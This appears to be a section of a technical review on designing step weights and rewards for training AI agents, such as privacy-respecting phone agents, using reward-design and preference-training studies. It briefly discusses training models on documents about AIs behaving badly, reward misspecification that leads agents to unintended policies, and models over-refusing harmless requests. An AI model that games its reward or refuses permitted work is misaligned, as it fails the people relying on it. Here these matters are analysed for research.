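OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found little lasting effect from training a model on documents about AIs behaving badly or well. The bad examples had an effect in tests that resembled the documents, but it tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. Neither kind of document made much difference in more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, report that their gains lasted through later reinforcement learning. The results may not conflict as much as they seem to, because the models and documents differed, and an account of what an AI did is not the same as an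 explanation of why. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that an explanation given early in training will continue to have an effect after later training.

None of these experiments weighted steps or compared weights with written reasons. Lin and colleagues' dataset would allow that comparison because some of its steps include a written explanation of the choice, such as why a privacy-first user opens a private window. Researchers could train one agent with the weights and another with the explanations, then test both on the map, the form and the train booking.

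### What developers say about rules and judgment

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does set. They worry that training a model on a narrow rule can teach it something broader than intended. A model taught to always recommend professional help when someone brings up their feelings, even when this doesn't help the person, might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person. This goes further than rule-tracking as defined here, because the model would learn a bad motive as well as an overbroad category.

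OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update keeps firm safety boundaries and a chain of command for conflicting instructions but drops much of the detailed style guidance.

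In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the new version differs little from the old in philosophy or practice. He also objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about hard cases. The torch app example has the same problem, because when every consideration favours the same answer, an example can't show which consideration should have decided it.

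Both documents describe the companies' aims. They are evidence of what experienced developers believe about generalisation, but the experiments above are better evidence of whether those beliefs are correct.

### When a fixed rule is the better choice

Askell and colleagues also describe the advantages of rules. People can see in advance what a rule requires and can tell when a model has broken it. Rules don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and it is harder to talk a model out of them. They think rules make most sense when mistakes are very costly, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model. The constitution therefore includes a few hard constraints that apply in every context.

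A phone agent also needs some of these rules. Suppose a page reached from a text message asks for the user's bank password. Suppose also that 5 percent of such requests are legitimate, that refusing a legitimate one does 1 unit of harm to the user, and that giving the password to a fraudster does 100. Always refusing then does 0.05 units of harm per request on average. An agent that judges each case does 0.2 units on average if its only errors are giving the password to a fraudster in 0.2 percent of all requests. The rule does a quarter as much harm, even though it is wrong 25 times as often.

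For location requests, by contrast, even mediocre judgment can do better than a rule of always refusing. If half of the requests are necessary, and the penalty is 1 for refusing a necessary request and 2 for granting an unnecessary one, then always refusing has an average penalty of 0.5 per request. An agent that wrongly grants 10 percent of all requests, and makes no other mistakes, has an average penalty of 0.2.

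The arguments for a rule only partly support a hand-set weight. Anyone can read a list of weights, but a designer who has audited them can still be surprised by the policy the agent learns. A weight also doesn't forbid anything. An agent that protects the password 99 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of giving it away at least once in 100 independent requests. A limit that has to hold in every context belongs in software that blocks the action. A high weight on refusing is defensible alongside such a block, because refusing is rarely the wrong choice and does little harm when it is, and because an agent that refuses by itself can look for another way to finish the task before it runs into the block.

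## How people choose weights and how the choice can be checked

The third premise for hand-set weights is that a designer can name the decisive steps in advance. The designer must also choose a weight for each one, which even experts find hard. Most of the evidence concerns rewards in reinforcement learning rather than weights in preference training, but the task is similar. In both, the designer rates the parts of an attempt so that the best attempt scores highest.

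### Thirty experts and four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, design a reward for a small game. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The agent's goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. The experts had to choose just four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

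Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 had the right best policy when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues computed the best policies directly, so poor training can't explain the failures.

The main cause was a habit of rating each state by how good it looks. One expert gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 to being both, 0.3 to hunger alone and −0.35 to thirst alone. Each rating seems sensible on its own, but the agent maximises the total over all steps. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. On a lucky trip, the agent walks there without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps and walks back hungry and thirsty, for a total of 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7. If it spends those 28 steps at the water instead, drinking whenever it gets thirsty, it collects about 5, so the best policy is to stay there and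 never eat.

Of the experts, 83 percent rated states in this way, and about 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up. One expert explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward with 0.5 for that state. A list that gives 2 points for refusing tracking and 1 for clearing the history can easily lead to the same mistake, because the points don't account for how often the agent can take each action or what it gives up to do so.

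### Numbers that suit one training method

Designers usually look for such mistakes by training an agent, watching it and changing the reward. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners said they refined their latest reward by trial and error. Eighteen watched a fully trained agent, and only two scored example trajectories.

A reward that passes this test may suit only the training method the designer used. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 versions of the four numbers and ranked the versions by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed either the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, and ranked the versions again. The rankings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. For 107 expert-written rewards, the correlations between pairs of training algorithms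 ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since each score is an average over ten agents. But reruns with 1,000 agents confirmed the most extreme cases. One reward gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.8 were not hungry for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps, compared with 13,000 when the factor was 0.99.

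The observed experts had the same problem. They tried about four rewards each, and 22 of them tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of those 22, or 68 percent, had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. That criterion is fairly easy to meet, because any rejected reward could do better under any of the algorithms. But some of the gaps were very large. One expert tried a reward that led to 138,000 steps without hunger under one algorithm, then submitted another that led to 1,000.

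### Trajectories that anyone can rank

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained self-driving cars. The eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had all written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

Knox and colleagues recommend checking a reward on trajectories that anyone can rank. For example, a car that stays parked has done better than one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. They could calculate the total reward for both trajectories under nine of the reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher total. A designer who only watches trained cars could miss this error, because a car that has learned to drive well rarely shows how it would choose between parking and crashing.

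The two rewards that passed failed a second check, which concerns risk. Write G for a trajectory's total reward and find the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

If a success is worth 10, parking 0 and a crash −50, an agent will prefer driving to staying parked as long as it crashes on fewer than one trip in six. None of the nine rewards required an agent to drive more safely than drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, although one of the nine came from a racing game.

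Designers may have a reason to set the crash penalty too low at first, since a car penalized heavily for crashes early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. They also accept trial and error when watching an agent changes the designer's mind about what good behaviour is. For example, a designer might reconsider after seeing a phone agent refuse to share its location with a map app.

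### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A single misranked pair proves that a reward is wrong but doesn't measure how wrong. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a number for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the designer compares the same pairs by total reward. Then

coefficient = (P − Q) / √[ (P + Q + X₀) · (P + Q + Y₀) ]

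where P is the number of pairs on which the two agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ pairs that only the person ties. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Without ties, it is the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement.

For example, suppose the driving rewards above included a fourth option, a car that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes otherwise. Its average reward is 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward and people's preferences agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A disagreement on any other pair would lower the coefficient by the same amount, even though this one involves a risk of death.

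Two harmless changes to a reward don't affect the coefficient. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and the other is potential-based shaping, provided the trajectories in each pair start from the same situations.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two rewards for the hunger game. They were right 65 percent of the time when they saw only the rewards and 93 percent when they also saw each reward's coefficient. However, the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the game's own score, which also determined which choice was right. The study therefore shows that practitioners can use the coefficient, but not that it would help them as much if it were based on a person's ranking. It also suggests that the method needs little labelling, since coefficients from 12 varied trajectories closely matched those from 1,200.

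### Eight weights for a lunar lander

In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to choose eight weights for a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. The labels came from one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips without seeing any reward figures. The participants all saw 15 of these pairs and the total reward their weights gave each clip, but only six saw the coefficient.

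The table shows four of the eight weights, ordered by final coefficient. A negative weight on distance rewards the lander for approaching the pad.

| Saw the coefficient | Distance | Main engine | Crash | Safe landing | Coefficient | Landings on the pad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −55.5 | 1 | 20 | 100 | 0.24 | 0 |
| No | 1 | 0.05 | −10 | 10 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Yes | 3 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0.42 | 0 |
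| No | −0.4 | −0.1 | −2 | 100 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Yes | −1 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0.62 | 100 |
| No | −2,000 | −1 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0.64 | 99.2 |
| No | −1 | −0.1 | −10 | 10 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 16.8 |
| Yes | −2 | −0.05 | −5 | 1,000 | 0.75 | 60 |
| Yes | −10 | −0.05 | −25 | 78 | 0.76 | 100 |
| Yes | −100 | 0 | −50 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 99.2 |

The participants had the same task and the same clips, but their weights on distance ranged from −2,000 to 3. Two participants rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad, and a third rewarded it for crashing. Very different weights can produce equally good landings, so the spread alone doesn't show that any of the weights were bad, but five of the 11 sets never produced a landing on the pad.

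Agents landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts when their weights came from people who saw the coefficient, and in 20 percent when the weights came from people who did not (p = 0.042, one-sided). All the landings in the second group came from one participant's weights, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. People who saw the coefficient also reported about 30 percent less mental workload, though they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who did not see it.

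A low coefficient reliably predicted failure. All three sets below 0.5 failed completely, and all four above 0.7 produced at least some landings. Between 0.6 and 0.7, two sets worked almost perfectly and two never worked. The sets at 0.62 and 0.68 had the same weights on distance, leg contact, crashing and landing, but the one with the higher coefficient failed. A likely reason is that the failed set had a penalty of 0.1 for each step with the main engine on. As in the hunger game, the small penalty adds up. Over a landing that needs 200 such steps, it totals 20, which cancels the difference between landing and crashing.

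### A weight as evidence of what the designer wants

Instead of taking a designer's numbers literally, one can ask what they reveal. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate reward for each environment and then infer one common reward. They assume that a designer tends to choose numbers that produce good behaviour in the environment at hand:

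P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp( β · R(ξ_w̃ ; w) )

Here w̃ is the designer's choice for environment M, w is a candidate for the true reward, and ξ_w̃ is the best trajectory in M according to w̃. R is the true reward of that trajectory if w is right, and β measures how reliable the designer is. Multiplying these probabilities over all environments shows which candidates fit every choice.

Suppose a phone agent behaves well in a shopping app whenever the weight on refusing permissions is above 1, and in a map app whenever it is below 3. The designer picks 10 for the shopping app and 0 for the map app. Neither weight works in both apps, and their average of 5 doesn't either. But a weight of 2 would produce the same behaviour in each app as the weight the designer picked for it, so 2 can be used for both. If the map app had needed a weight below 0.5, no single weight would have worked, which would suggest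 that the rule needs to distinguish between the apps.

In experiments with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 on a robot arm, designing a reward separately for each environment took 51 percent less time on average, and the resulting rewards lost 70 percent less of the achievable reward in new environments. The advantage largely disappeared when every environment contained all the relevant features, because the designer then had to consider all of them each time. Ratner and colleagues also showed participants the trajectory they were supposed to produce, whereas someone designing a phone agent first has to work out what good behaviour is.

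### When a language model does the tuning

Language models can now write a reward, train an agent on it and revise the reward after seeing the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots and tests 30 design choices, of which only four clearly help. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights, with diminishing returns.

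Even when the search for weights is automated, people still need to check whether the result is what they want. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced them. On simple manipulation tasks, their ratings of whether the robot had done the task closely followed the benchmark scores (a rank correlation of 0.78). The correlation was only 0.36 for robots that assist people and 0.26 for humanoid robots. The raters found the movement unnatural in all nine humanoid policies that earned at least 75 percent of the target reward. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

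The raters often couldn't tell from a video whether the robot was touching the right place or how hard it was pressing. Claude Opus 5, which judged the same behaviour, was least accurate on the policies with the highest scores. People who label a phone agent's trajectories therefore need a record of what each app received and stored, since a video of the screen may not show it.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also describes a check that was too easy to pass. Before training, the check tested whether each proposed reward gave an expert demonstration a higher total than random behaviour, and it rejected none of about 600 proposals. Obvious comparisons catch gross errors, as they did with the driving rewards, but a useful test also needs trajectories that a plausible rule might rank wrongly.

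### A check for step weights

These findings suggest a way to check step weights. The designer sets aside trajectories that weren't used in training or in setting the weights, and asks people who haven't seen the scoring rules to rank them. The designer then compares that ranking with the weighted scores at several weights. After training, people judge the agent's behaviour in the same way.

Suppose a user who puts privacy first asks an agent to order dinner from a delivery app. The designer's list gives 0.4 times a weight w for each refusal or log-out, and the third column shows the reward from other steps. Raters see whether dinner arrived and what data the app kept, and they rank E first, then A, B, C and D.

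| Trajectory | Listed privacy steps | Other reward | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 5 | w = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shares location once, refuses tracking | 1 | 4 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 6 | 10 |
| B: refuses location and tracking, saves home address in a profile | 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8 | 16 |
| C: accepts everything | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D: refuses four requests, order fails | 4 | −1 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 7 | 23 |
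| E: orders as a guest, refuses location and tracking, logs out | 3 | 4 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Coefficient | | | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Five trajectories form ten pairs. At w = 3, only A and B are in the wrong order, so the coefficient is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Every weight between 2.5 and 3.75 gives the same result. To choose within that range, the designer would need labels on new trajectories that those weights rank differently.

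The coefficient is 0.4 at both w = 1 and w = 5, but the errors at w = 5 are worse. At w = 1, the misranked pairs involve only orders that arrived, while at w = 5 the failed order ranks above two successful ones. The designer should therefore check which pairs are misranked as well as the coefficient. E ranks first at every weight between about 0.83 and 12.5, so within that range an agent that can always order as a guest would choose well even when much of the ranking is wrong. Without a guest option, the agent would choose B at w = 3, although people prefer A.

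No positive weight puts A above B, because B has the same other reward and one more listed step. The list has no entry for saving the address. Adding a penalty of 0.45 for that step, also multiplied by w, lowers B to 5.05 at w = 3 and makes all ten pairs agree. But a penalty of 0.5 would put B below C, so the 0.45 is fitted to these five trajectories, and the designer needs new ones to test it.

A weight can rank every trajectory correctly and still make the agent take risks that users would reject. Suppose the agent must choose between C for certain and a gamble that leads to E with probability p and to D otherwise. At w = 3, the two choices have equal scores when p · 7.6 + (1 − p) · 3.8 = 5, which gives p = 0.32. An agent maximising this score would therefore accept up to a 68 percent chance of no dinner for a chance of better privacy. At w = 1, the limit is about 4 percent. If users find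 68 percent far too high, a larger penalty for a failed order would lower it without changing the ranking of the five trajectories.

These scores test the designer's list but not the policy trained from it. With weighted DPO, the designer should repeat the comparison after training, using the weighted sum of log ratios. As the train-booking example showed, that sum can favour the wrong trajectory even when the step rewards are right. Training agents with several weights and for different lengths of time is also worthwhile, because a weight that works in one setup may fail in another.

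People who have never seen the list should make the final judgment. They would compare the weighted agent's attempts with those of an agent trained on equal weights, shown in random order and with the same record of what each app kept. With 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a 60 percent preference for the weighted agent would be borderline evidence that the weights helped. The sample should include tasks where a listed action is wrong, such as refusing to share a location with a map app. Otherwise, the raters may never see the mistakes that matter most.

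## Weights estimated from data

A developer can estimate the weight for each kind of step from finished attempts, demonstrations or preference labels instead of choosing it. This avoids the arithmetic mistakes experts make when they set rewards by hand. But an estimated weight always measures some other quantity, such as a step's effect on success, and that may not be what the user cares about.

### Steps that change the outcome

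Li and colleagues train only on steps where a different action turned a failed attempt into a success. To find candidate steps, they have a stronger model propose five other actions at each step of a failed attempt and score them, along with the agent's own action, from 0 to 1. A step qualifies for a rerun if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65.

After this training, an agent with 8 billion parameters answered 49.5 percent of 103 questions from the GAIA benchmark, up from 35.9 percent. The agent reached only 38.9 percent when it was trained on every step according to the stronger model's scores. The table shows the results when Li and colleagues removed either the scores or the reruns.

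| How the method selects steps | GAIA (%) | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and successful rerun | 49.5 | 671 |
| Successful rerun only | 48.5 | 1,967 |
| Scores only | 43.6 | 4,126 |

The reruns matter most for accuracy. The scores add about one correct answer, but they cut the number of pairs by two thirds. Building the data took about 168 million tokens beyond the agent's own attempts, compared with 141 million for scoring every step without reruns.

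Li and colleagues also sorted a sample of the candidate steps by type of error. Choosing the wrong tool or wording a search badly made up 26 percent, faulty reasoning 25 percent, and misunderstanding the task 13 percent. A designer who gave extra weight to only one category would therefore have missed most of the important steps in research tasks like these.

A successful rerun doesn't prove that the new action caused the success, because an agent's later actions vary from run to run. Suppose the agent has a 20 percent chance of success from some point, whichever action it takes there. If it tries five alternatives, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will succeed and make the step look critical. Repeating the original action just as often would expose such cases, but the method compares the reruns only with the one attempt that failed. The method also requires returning to an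 earlier situation, which is hard if the agent has already sent a payment.

*GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates a step's effect from repeated completions. The model solves a reasoning problem, then completes the solution four more times from each step. If one of the four completions that start before a step is correct, and three of the four that start after it are correct, the step's advantage is 0.5. The method picks the step with the largest advantage, restarts from that point to generate new solutions, and trains on them. With DPO, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 82.4 to 86.8 percent. With PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, it reached 87.9 percent, compared with 79.9 percent with restarts at random steps and 79.6 percent with no restarts.

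The repetition made PPO training take 1.9 times as long, and four completions still give a noisy estimate. If the true success rate is 50 percent throughout, a step with no effect will appear to raise it by 50 percentage points or more about one time in seven. In a long solution, the step with the largest estimated advantage may rank first by chance. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving up to about 12 completions per step.

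They also asked 50 students to pick the most critical step in five solutions. Between 44 and 88 percent chose the method's step, depending on the problem. The other three options were random steps, though, so the students might have named a different step if they had seen the whole solution without suggestions.

### When both attempts succeed

Weights based on success can't reflect a preference about how the agent does a task. In the YouTube example, the video plays in both attempts, so Li and colleagues' method, which starts from failures, would examine neither. If every completion plays the video whether or not the agent accepts tracking, the advantage of refusing is zero. If refusing sometimes breaks the page and lowers the chance of success from 98 to 95 percent, the advantage is −0.03, and training slightly discourages the agent from protecting the user's privacy.

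Lin and colleagues designed their privacy weights for this case. Subtracting a privacy penalty from the outcome would make the difference visible, but the designer would then have to set the penalty by hand.

Reruns could still help if people judged the results. A developer could swap "accept tracking" for "refuse tracking", let the agent finish, and ask people whether they prefer the new trajectory or the original. If nothing else differs, the swapped step explains their answer. However, a person would have to compare trajectories for every candidate step, including the many where no one cares about the swap.

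### Closeness to a demonstration

Expert demonstrations show how to do a task as well as whether it succeeded. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use them to weight the steps of labelled trajectories when training a reward model for simulated robot arms. For each step, the method finds the most similar situation and action in a demonstration and measures the distance d_t between them. The weight is

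w_t = exp(−d_t / τ) / Σ_j exp(−d_j / τ)

The weights in a trajectory add up to 1, and a smaller τ concentrates them on the closest matches. With τ = 0.7, three steps at distances of 0.1, 0.8 and 1.5 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

With one demonstration and 200 preference labels, robots trained this way succeeded in 68.7 percent of attempts on average across eight tasks, compared with 42.5 percent for robots trained with equal weights. Success rose from 23.2 to 74.8 percent in a sweeping task but only from 44.0 to 48.4 percent in turning a dial. The robots trained with equal weights had no demonstration to learn from, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the demonstration from that of the weights. But pretraining the robot or its reward model on the same demonstration brought little benefit, which suggests that the weighting itself helped.

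The method needs little compute for the search and only one demonstration. But how closely a step resembles an expert's doesn't measure how important it is. In a rejected trajectory, the decisive step is often one that an expert would never take. If a phone agent types the user's home address into a permanent profile, no demonstration contains a close match, so that step gets little weight, while opening the app matches the demonstration exactly and gets a lot. This may be less of a problem for robot arms, because moving closer to the goal usually also means moving closer to what the expert did.

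How well the weights work also depends on the training method. When Gao and colleagues combined them with LiRE, which uses a different preference model, the combination performed worse than either method alone.

### Weights from preference labels

Other methods estimate the weights from the same labels that train the policy. These weights can reflect a preference between two successful attempts, but so far researchers have tested the methods mostly on the tokens of single answers.

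The strongest version of *TIS-DPO* trains its two contrasting models with ordinary DPO, one on the original labels and the other on reversed labels. If the first model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the second gives it 0.2, the token gets a weight of 2 in a preferred answer and 0.5 in a rejected one. The method limits the weights so that no token dominates.

When Llama-2-7B was trained with estimated weights, a safety classifier judged 96.7 percent of its answers to harmful requests safe, compared with 74.4 percent after DPO and 74.9 percent when every weight was 1. Helpfulness hardly changed, but the helpfulness test used ordinary requests, so it wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. In the paper's example, safety-related words carry the highest weights, which would also happen if the model were learning to recognise a style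 of refusal.

Random weights reduced the share of safe answers to 21 percent. The paper describes these weights as random numbers between −0.5 and 1.5. If that is literally true, about a quarter of them were negative and trained the model in the wrong direction, so the result may not show that bad weights are generally far worse than none.

The two extra models add two rounds of training. A version that needs less compute prompts a single model to be harmless and then harmful, and compares the resulting probabilities. On Mistral-7B, this version did slightly worse than DPO, with 80.1 percent safe answers against 81.2 percent.

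A rejected answer usually contains a lot that is right, so Dutulescu and colleagues weight each of its tokens separately. For each token, they compute the gradient, which is the direction in which the model would change to make that token more likely. They compare it with the gradient for the preferred answer and with the average gradient over all preferred answers. If the directions agree, penalising the token would undo something useful, so it gets a lower weight. The weights stay between 0.27 and 0.73, compared with 1 in DPO.

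The method averaged 41.99 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.02 for DPO and 41.34 for TIS-DPO. Nearly three quarters of the gain over DPO came from one reasoning benchmark and one coding benchmark, and accuracy on GPQA science questions fell from 33.3 to 29.8 percent. The method also avoided DPO's decline at low β, averaging 47.8 at a β of 0.002. Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run, but the same weights can be used in many runs.

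These weights measure interference with learning, not importance to a user. "Accept tracking" and "refuse tracking" appear on the same screen and share most of their words, so their gradients may well point in similar directions. If they do, the method would only lightly penalize the action that made the user reject the trajectory.

In PORT, Zhu and colleagues rank all the tokens in a batch by how probable the model considers them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight at each position is

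w = 1.5 · exp(−0.3 · (F_l − F_w))

where F_l is the rank of the rejected token and F_w the rank of the preferred one. If the model finds the rejected token much more likely, the formula treats the label as suspect and lowers the weight. This adds almost no computation. When the researchers flipped 40 percent of the labels, 53 percent of the trained model's answers were safe, compared with 38 percent for DPO and 48 percent for the best rival.

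Part of that gain may come from the size of the weights, which range from 1.11 to 2.02 and so raise β at every position. A fair comparison would include DPO with a higher β. The ranks are also a rough guide to the quantity that should determine the weights in theory, with a correlation of 0.45.

PORT's assumption can be backwards for personal preferences. If the reference policy accepts tracking with probability 0.8 and refuses with probability 0.2, PORT treats a label in favour of refusing as a likely error and gives it less weight than a label that confirms what the agent already does. But these are the steps where a privacy-first user needs training to change the agent's behaviour.

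All these estimates also need enough labels to separate the steps that matter from those that accompany them. Dutulescu and colleagues had about 209,000 pairs, while the phone dataset has 151. If every privacy-first annotator both opens a private window and refuses tracking, no method can tell from the labels which of the two the user cares about more, though a designer can ask the user.

### Hand-set and estimated weights on the same task

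Few experiments directly compare hand-set weights with weights estimated from data. The closest match for individual agent steps is *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses DPO to train a second model on pairs of better and worse attempts by the agent. The reward for a step is β times the log ratio between this model and the agent's previous policy.

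In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, the agent solved 85.9 percent of puzzles when only the outcome earned a reward. It solved 87.5 percent with the game's built-in step penalties added, and 93.0 percent with the learned step rewards. Each figure comes from a single run. Over three runs, the learned rewards averaged 91.7 percent and outcomes alone 86.3 percent, so the learned rewards probably help, but their lead over the hand-set penalties is less certain. No one had tuned those penalties for this agent, either.

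The second model needs only a label for which attempt is better, and the label can be based on something other than success. In simulated conversations, Liu and colleagues used a score for how fully the agent achieved its social goal. A user's preference between two successful attempts could also serve as the label, which makes this approach a natural alternative to hand-set privacy weights.

More comparisons exist for rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge, usually a language model, applies to a whole answer or attempt. Rubric weights apply to criteria instead of steps, but the designer still has to choose the numbers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to combine the criteria. Either the judge checks each one separately and a formula adds up the results with fixed weights, or the judge reads the whole list, including the weights, and gives one overall score.

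Training on overall scores can work much better than standard rubric training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 47.6 over three runs with overall scores and 29.5 with standard rubric training. The weights may not explain the whole difference, because an overall score replaces both weighting and aggregation. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) separates the two, defining weighting as rescaling each criterion and aggregation as how the scores are converted and combined. The redesigned rubric proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reached 45.8, which closes most of the gap without relying on the judge's overall score.

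Changing only the weights makes little difference. *RUBAS* (2026), on training agents to act safely, compared one fixed set of weights, chosen by rule of thumb, with weights that the judge model generated for each task. Across three models, the fixed weights led by 0.1 to 3.0 points on safety, while usefulness differed by at most a point in either direction. A sensible fixed choice can therefore match case-by-case judgment. Because the judge's weights were a model's opinion about each task rather than an estimate from results, the experiment doesn't show whether weights fitted to data would do better.

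*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria the same and varied how their scores were combined. A more elaborate weighting scheme added at most 0.27 percentage points of accuracy. The paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more than the weighting, as it did in the food-delivery example.

Estimation did bring a modest gain in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), which replaces fixed points with estimates of how hard each criterion is to satisfy and how well it separates good answers from bad ones, a technique from educational testing. The model scored 1.7 points higher on average across four datasets than with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The technique assumes that all criteria measure one underlying quality. That is reasonable for a medical answer but not for a phone agent whose users disagree about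 whether refusing tracking is good or bad.

### Correcting hand-set weights with data

A designer can combine the two approaches. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), on predicting whether a coding agent will succeed, starts with rubric weights from a teacher model. The paper notes that such weights can overemphasise secondary behaviour, so it keeps the criteria but adjusts the weights until the weighted scores rank recorded attempts as closely as possible to the order of their final results. For step weights, people's rankings could replace the final results, as in the earlier check on held-out trajectories.

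A weight fitted to only a few rankings will be noisy, so it makes sense to keep it near the hand-set one. Suppose the designer chose a weight of 4 and the fitted weight is 1. If the two are equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale, the best compromise is their geometric mean, 2. With four times as many rankings and the same fitted weight, the compromise falls to about 1.3. As rankings accumulate, the designer's choice has less influence, so a bad guess does less damage.

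*MetaRubric* (2026) adjusts weights during training instead. The designer sorts criteria into four classes, from optional qualities to things an answer must avoid, and gives each class a base weight. The method then multiplies the base weight by a factor that grows for groups of criteria the model keeps failing. Limits on this factor are meant to preserve the rubric's priorities.

Raising the weights of criteria that the agent often fails could backfire if a criterion is wrong. Suppose the list includes "never share the user's location" and the agent rightly shares it with a map app. The method would count each share as a failure and raise the rule's weight, which would push the agent harder to withhold the location even when it should share it. People would need to review the criteria with the highest failure rates before the method raises their weights.

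Letting weights change can still be useful because, as *MatrixReward* (2026) points out, a criterion's importance to a person may not match how useful it is for learning at that moment. If the agent already refuses tracking in every attempt, comparing those attempts teaches it nothing more about tracking, however much the user cares. Designers could therefore use hand-set weights early in training, when learned estimates are least reliable, and later replace them with weights fitted to people's rankings. The agent might then forget rare steps, as it might when a designer fades out advice.
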